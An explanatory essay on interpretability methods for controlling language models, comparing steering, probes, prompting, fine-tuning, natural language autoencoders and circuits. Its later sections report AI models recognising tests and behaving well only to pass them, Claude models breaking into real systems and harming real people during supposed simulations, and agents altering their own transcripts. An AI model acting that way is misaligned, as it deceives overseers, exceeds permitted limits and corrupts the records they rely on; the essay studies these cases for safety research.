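Even if an intervention on a refusal circuit passes every test so far, it is worth the effort only if it works better than simpler methods or does something they can't. Developers can add a sentence to an assistant's instructions in minutes, and they already fine-tune assistants to refuse. An engineer could also train a probe, a small classifier that detects harmful requests from the model's internal activity, and have ordinary software block the reply whenever the probe flags one.

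### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should use the same target behaviour for every method, the same examples to develop each one and the same new cases to test it. Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. If a researcher tries 50 combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector but only one wording for the prompt, steering may do better only because it was tuned more.

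Researchers should weigh side effects by how often they would occur in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. With method A, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones, while with method B it refuses 90% and 1%. Over a million requests, the model refuses 50 more harmful requests with A than with B, but also about 70,000 more harmless ones. If the methods have adjustable strengths, researchers can set them so that the model refuses the same share of harmless requests with each, then compare how many harmful requests it refuses.

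Finding a circuit with ACDC takes a lot of computing time even on small models, and running an intervention such as DySCO slows generation. A prompt adds a few tokens to each request, and fine-tuning adds nothing to a request once training is over. All of these methods need retesting when the model changes, but with circuit-based control the circuit may also have to be found again.

A probe or steering vector uses a direction in the model's activations, which researchers can find without knowing which components produce it or respond to it. A circuit is a claim about those components. A successful steering vector is therefore evidence that steering works, but it supports circuit research only if researchers used a circuit to help find the vector.

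### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared many of these methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In its steering test, each method had to work a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

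> score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

AxBench gives an output an overall score of zero if any of its ratings is zero, so nonsense that contains the concept scores nothing. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive. AxBench also tested how well methods detect a concept. Simple directions, such as the difference between average activity with and without the concept, did best on this test, and sparse autoencoders again did poorly.

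AxBench did not test circuits. Its steering task also suits prompting, because the concepts are easy to request and nothing in the conversation conflicts with the request. However, a refusal instruction has to keep working when users write prompts to override it.

Later results do not clearly favour either steering or prompting. A new steering method from Xenos and colleagues held up better than a system prompt over 20 turns of conversation, but asking Qwen3-8B for a figure of speech in Bengali worked better than steering it with vectors from other languages.

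Steering has a clearer advantage where neither a prompt nor training data can easily produce the change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to stop noticing tests would have required very realistic examples, which are difficult to make.

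The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. They also say a core difficulty is showing that such an intervention reveals how the model would otherwise behave, because the intervention might have side effects.

### Correcting an agent that asks needless questions

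*Human Interventions as Labels*, an October 2026 study by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, compared prompting, steering and two kinds of fine-tuning as ways to correct an agent that asks a question when a request is clear. The agent receives a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with a list that makes it clear and once with a list that makes it ambiguous.

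The team screened 13 model families and kept the five that sometimes, but not always, asked needless questions about clear requests. Four of them (Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 3 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B) did so for 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, for 36%. An automated overseer with access to the right answers marked each mistake and supplied a correction, and human annotators agreed closely with its verdicts.

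The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. They then shifted the model's activity along the probe's direction, at a layer and strength chosen on training cases. This turned 72–100% of needless questions in new cases into actions, depending on the model. The best layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network. Shifting activity along random directions at the same layers changed none of the questions. However, the team ran this control only at a milder strength, and the random shifts barely moved the activity. At that strength, the probe's direction changed only 12–20% of the questions in four of the models.

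A second probe detected whether the request was ambiguous. In every model except Phi-4, this probe indicated that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask about it. The team tried changing this signal in two models, and it had almost no effect on whether they asked. A probe can therefore be accurate even when changing the signal it reads has little effect on the model's behaviour. Training these models to recognise ambiguity better would probably not have fixed the fault, because they already contained that information and the decision to ask did not depend on it.

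The researchers combined the probes to control Qwen, steering it only when the ambiguity probe indicated a clear request and the other probe predicted a question. As an alternative to steering, they added an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions. The table shows how often the overseer had to intervene in three runs of 200 new cases. The overseer watched only some of these cases.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
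|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| Steering gated by the probes | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Steering cut total failures, including those in cases the overseer did not watch, from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The agent still asked nearly all the questions it should have. However, it acted on ambiguous requests slightly more often (11, 8 and 9 times, up from 8, 6 and 5), which is a more serious mistake than asking a needless question.

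The comparison was a limited test of prompting because it used one short instruction in a 3-billion-parameter model. Worked examples in the prompt might have done better. In Gemma, the researchers also found a steering direction using fewer resources, by comparing the model's activity when it was told always to ask with its activity when it was told never to ask. Steering along this direction cut the overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from the corrections. The same probes decided when to steer in both cases, and the researchers conclude that these probes make the method selective.

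### Localised editing against ordinary fine-tuning

Gated steering requires running probes on every request, so the team also tried to build the correction into the weights. They used LoRA to train two versions of each model on the same corrections with the same settings. One version trained only a band of layers around the site they had located, and the other trained every layer. To pass, a version had to:

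- at least halve the overseer's interventions
- reduce the overseer's workload by at least 50%
- lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions
- lose no more than 5 points on a 50-item test of general ability

The team set these limits before the runs and repeated the whole process three times for each model except Gemma.

| Model | Located layers only: passes | Main failure | All layers: passes | Main failure |
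|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | None | 0 of 3 | Lost 11–14 justified questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | Never asked | 1 of 1 | None |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | Lost 12–15 justified questions | 3 of 3 | None |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | Lost 51–92 justified questions | 2 of 3 | Lost 15 justified questions |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | Workload fell too little | 3 of 3 | None |

Ordinary fine-tuning passed 9 of 13 runs and the localised version passed 4, even though the site was causally important in all five models. The results again show that a site where steering works is not necessarily the right place to train.

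Phi-4's failures depend partly on how the study measures workload:

> workload = (cases watched + 2 × interventions) / all cases

In one run, the overseer watched 61 of 200 cases and intervened 10 times. Counting each intervention twice, the workload was (61 + 20) / 200 = 0.405. Localised editing reduced it by only 28%, to 0.290, because most of the workload was watching. The same edit cut Phi-4's total failures from 28 to 10.

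Localised editing succeeded in Qwen. Training every layer also introduced a new fault: in about 10–15% of test cases, the agent repeated a question the user had already answered. But the main comparison was only with training every layer, so an equally narrow band of layers elsewhere in Qwen might have worked just as well, as training random weights did in Mistral 7B for Chen and colleagues. In Gemma, a localised edit did not work until it covered 18 of the 26 layers. Bands of 8–12 layers taught the model never to ask, and three layers were too few for it to learn the corrections.

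The researchers also tried to predict which models would suit localised editing. They wrote one rule based on the geometry of the directions and another based on the depth of the site. Both failed on new models, so for now an engineer has to try both kinds of training.

On the same Qwen cases, the workload was 0.225 after the localised edit, 0.205 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.385 with gated steering. Fine-tuning therefore removed more of the fault than steering did, but steering is easier to switch off if it causes problems.

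The easiest repair in the study required no change to the model. The researchers had first planned to study agents that asked a reasonable question again after it had been answered. Three models did this in 45–67% of cases. In both of the models they retested, the fault disappeared once the surrounding software included the agent's earlier question in the prompt. A circuit search could have found components involved in repeating the question, but the cause was text missing from the prompt. The researchers suggest checking the software first, then trying a prompt, then gated steering, and editing the weights last.

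### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which includes Nanda and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures its progress on specific tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team starts with the simplest methods, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

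One team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more accurately, but this did not show what the features could be used for. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, while building a dataset worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

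A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had focused on explaining models completely by breaking them into components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend in its own testing, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

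Two well-resourced teams made these decisions based on where they expect useful results, after years of trying the alternative. But the decisions are judgements about research priorities, not tests of whether a particular circuit can control a particular model. The case for monitoring internal activity also doesn't depend on circuits. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating this activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

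### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the model's activity h at one token and one layer, and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as:

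> variance explained = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained both networks on text summaries, which gave scores of about 0.3–0.4 and encouraged readable descriptions. The main training raised the scores to 0.6–0.8.

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it produced any Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. NLAs helped the engineers find a simple fix, correcting the data, but were not themselves used to control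 the model.

The audit also found cases where Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody can check this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of test recognition were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors with NLAs were better than those using other methods at finding why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly.

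Individual descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than factual accuracy. For example, an NLA might describe a passage about a royal dynasty by mentioning a particular king who does not appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The descriptions are therefore good enough to give an auditor ideas to check by other means, but they are a much weaker basis for automatically blocking a user's request.

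NLAs can also change behaviour, though less reliably. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that should end in "rabbit", the researchers edited the NLA's description of the model's activity, replacing references to rabbits with mice. They then reconstructed the activity from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The researchers wanted to show that the description reflected something the model was using, not to compete with other steering methods.

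For a known behaviour such as complying with harmful requests, a probe needs far less computation than an NLA, which has to run another large model to write each description. The NLA is more useful when the engineer doesn't yet know what to look for. Neither method shows which components produced the activity or what later components do with it.

### What circuits could still contribute

The agent study shows why those connections matter. Most of the models contained the information that a request was clear, but it did not affect whether they asked a question. Someone investigating a serious incident faces the same problem, since evidence that a model represented its target as a real company would not show whether that representation affected what the model did.

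Two recent investigations raise questions of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey lists both among the interpretability team's recent work because such investigations often depend on finding out what the model was representing when it acted and what influenced its decision.

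A model's own account may not settle this. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the second incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Transcripts can also be unreliable because agents may have altered them. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, Henry (2026) points out that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined by METR, an independent evaluator.

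Investigators could use circuits to trace which parts of the input and which internal steps led to the action. But attribution graphs often give no clear answer. Each one also explains only a single token, so investigators would first have to use the transcript, a probe or an NLA to find the few tokens where the decision seems to occur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used attribution graphs in a supporting role, as one of their methods for checking hypotheses from their NLAs.

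Looking inside the model can also change how simpler methods compare. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how. Anyone comparing the methods only by the models' answers would have judged these ones successful. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons rather than complete circuits, but they were investigating the same question as circuit researchers, which is how the model produces the new behaviour.

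Nanda and colleagues think ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, judged by its results on practical tasks. They want their own work to be useful within about ten years, so someone with a longer horizon might reasonably put more effort into reverse-engineering. The case for it would also be stronger if neurons do prove readable at scale, since circuits would then be easier to find.

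An engineer working on refusal could start by training a probe for harmful requests and testing it on the ones the assistant wrongly complies with. If the probe misses those requests, the model may not be representing them as harmful, and the obvious next step is to try more varied training examples. If the probe detects them and the assistant complies anyway, blocking the reply whenever the probe fires may be enough. A circuit search makes most sense when this blocks too many harmless requests or when fine-tuning keeps failing on the same cases. By then the engineer would know to trace the connection between the model's representation of harm and its decision to refuse.
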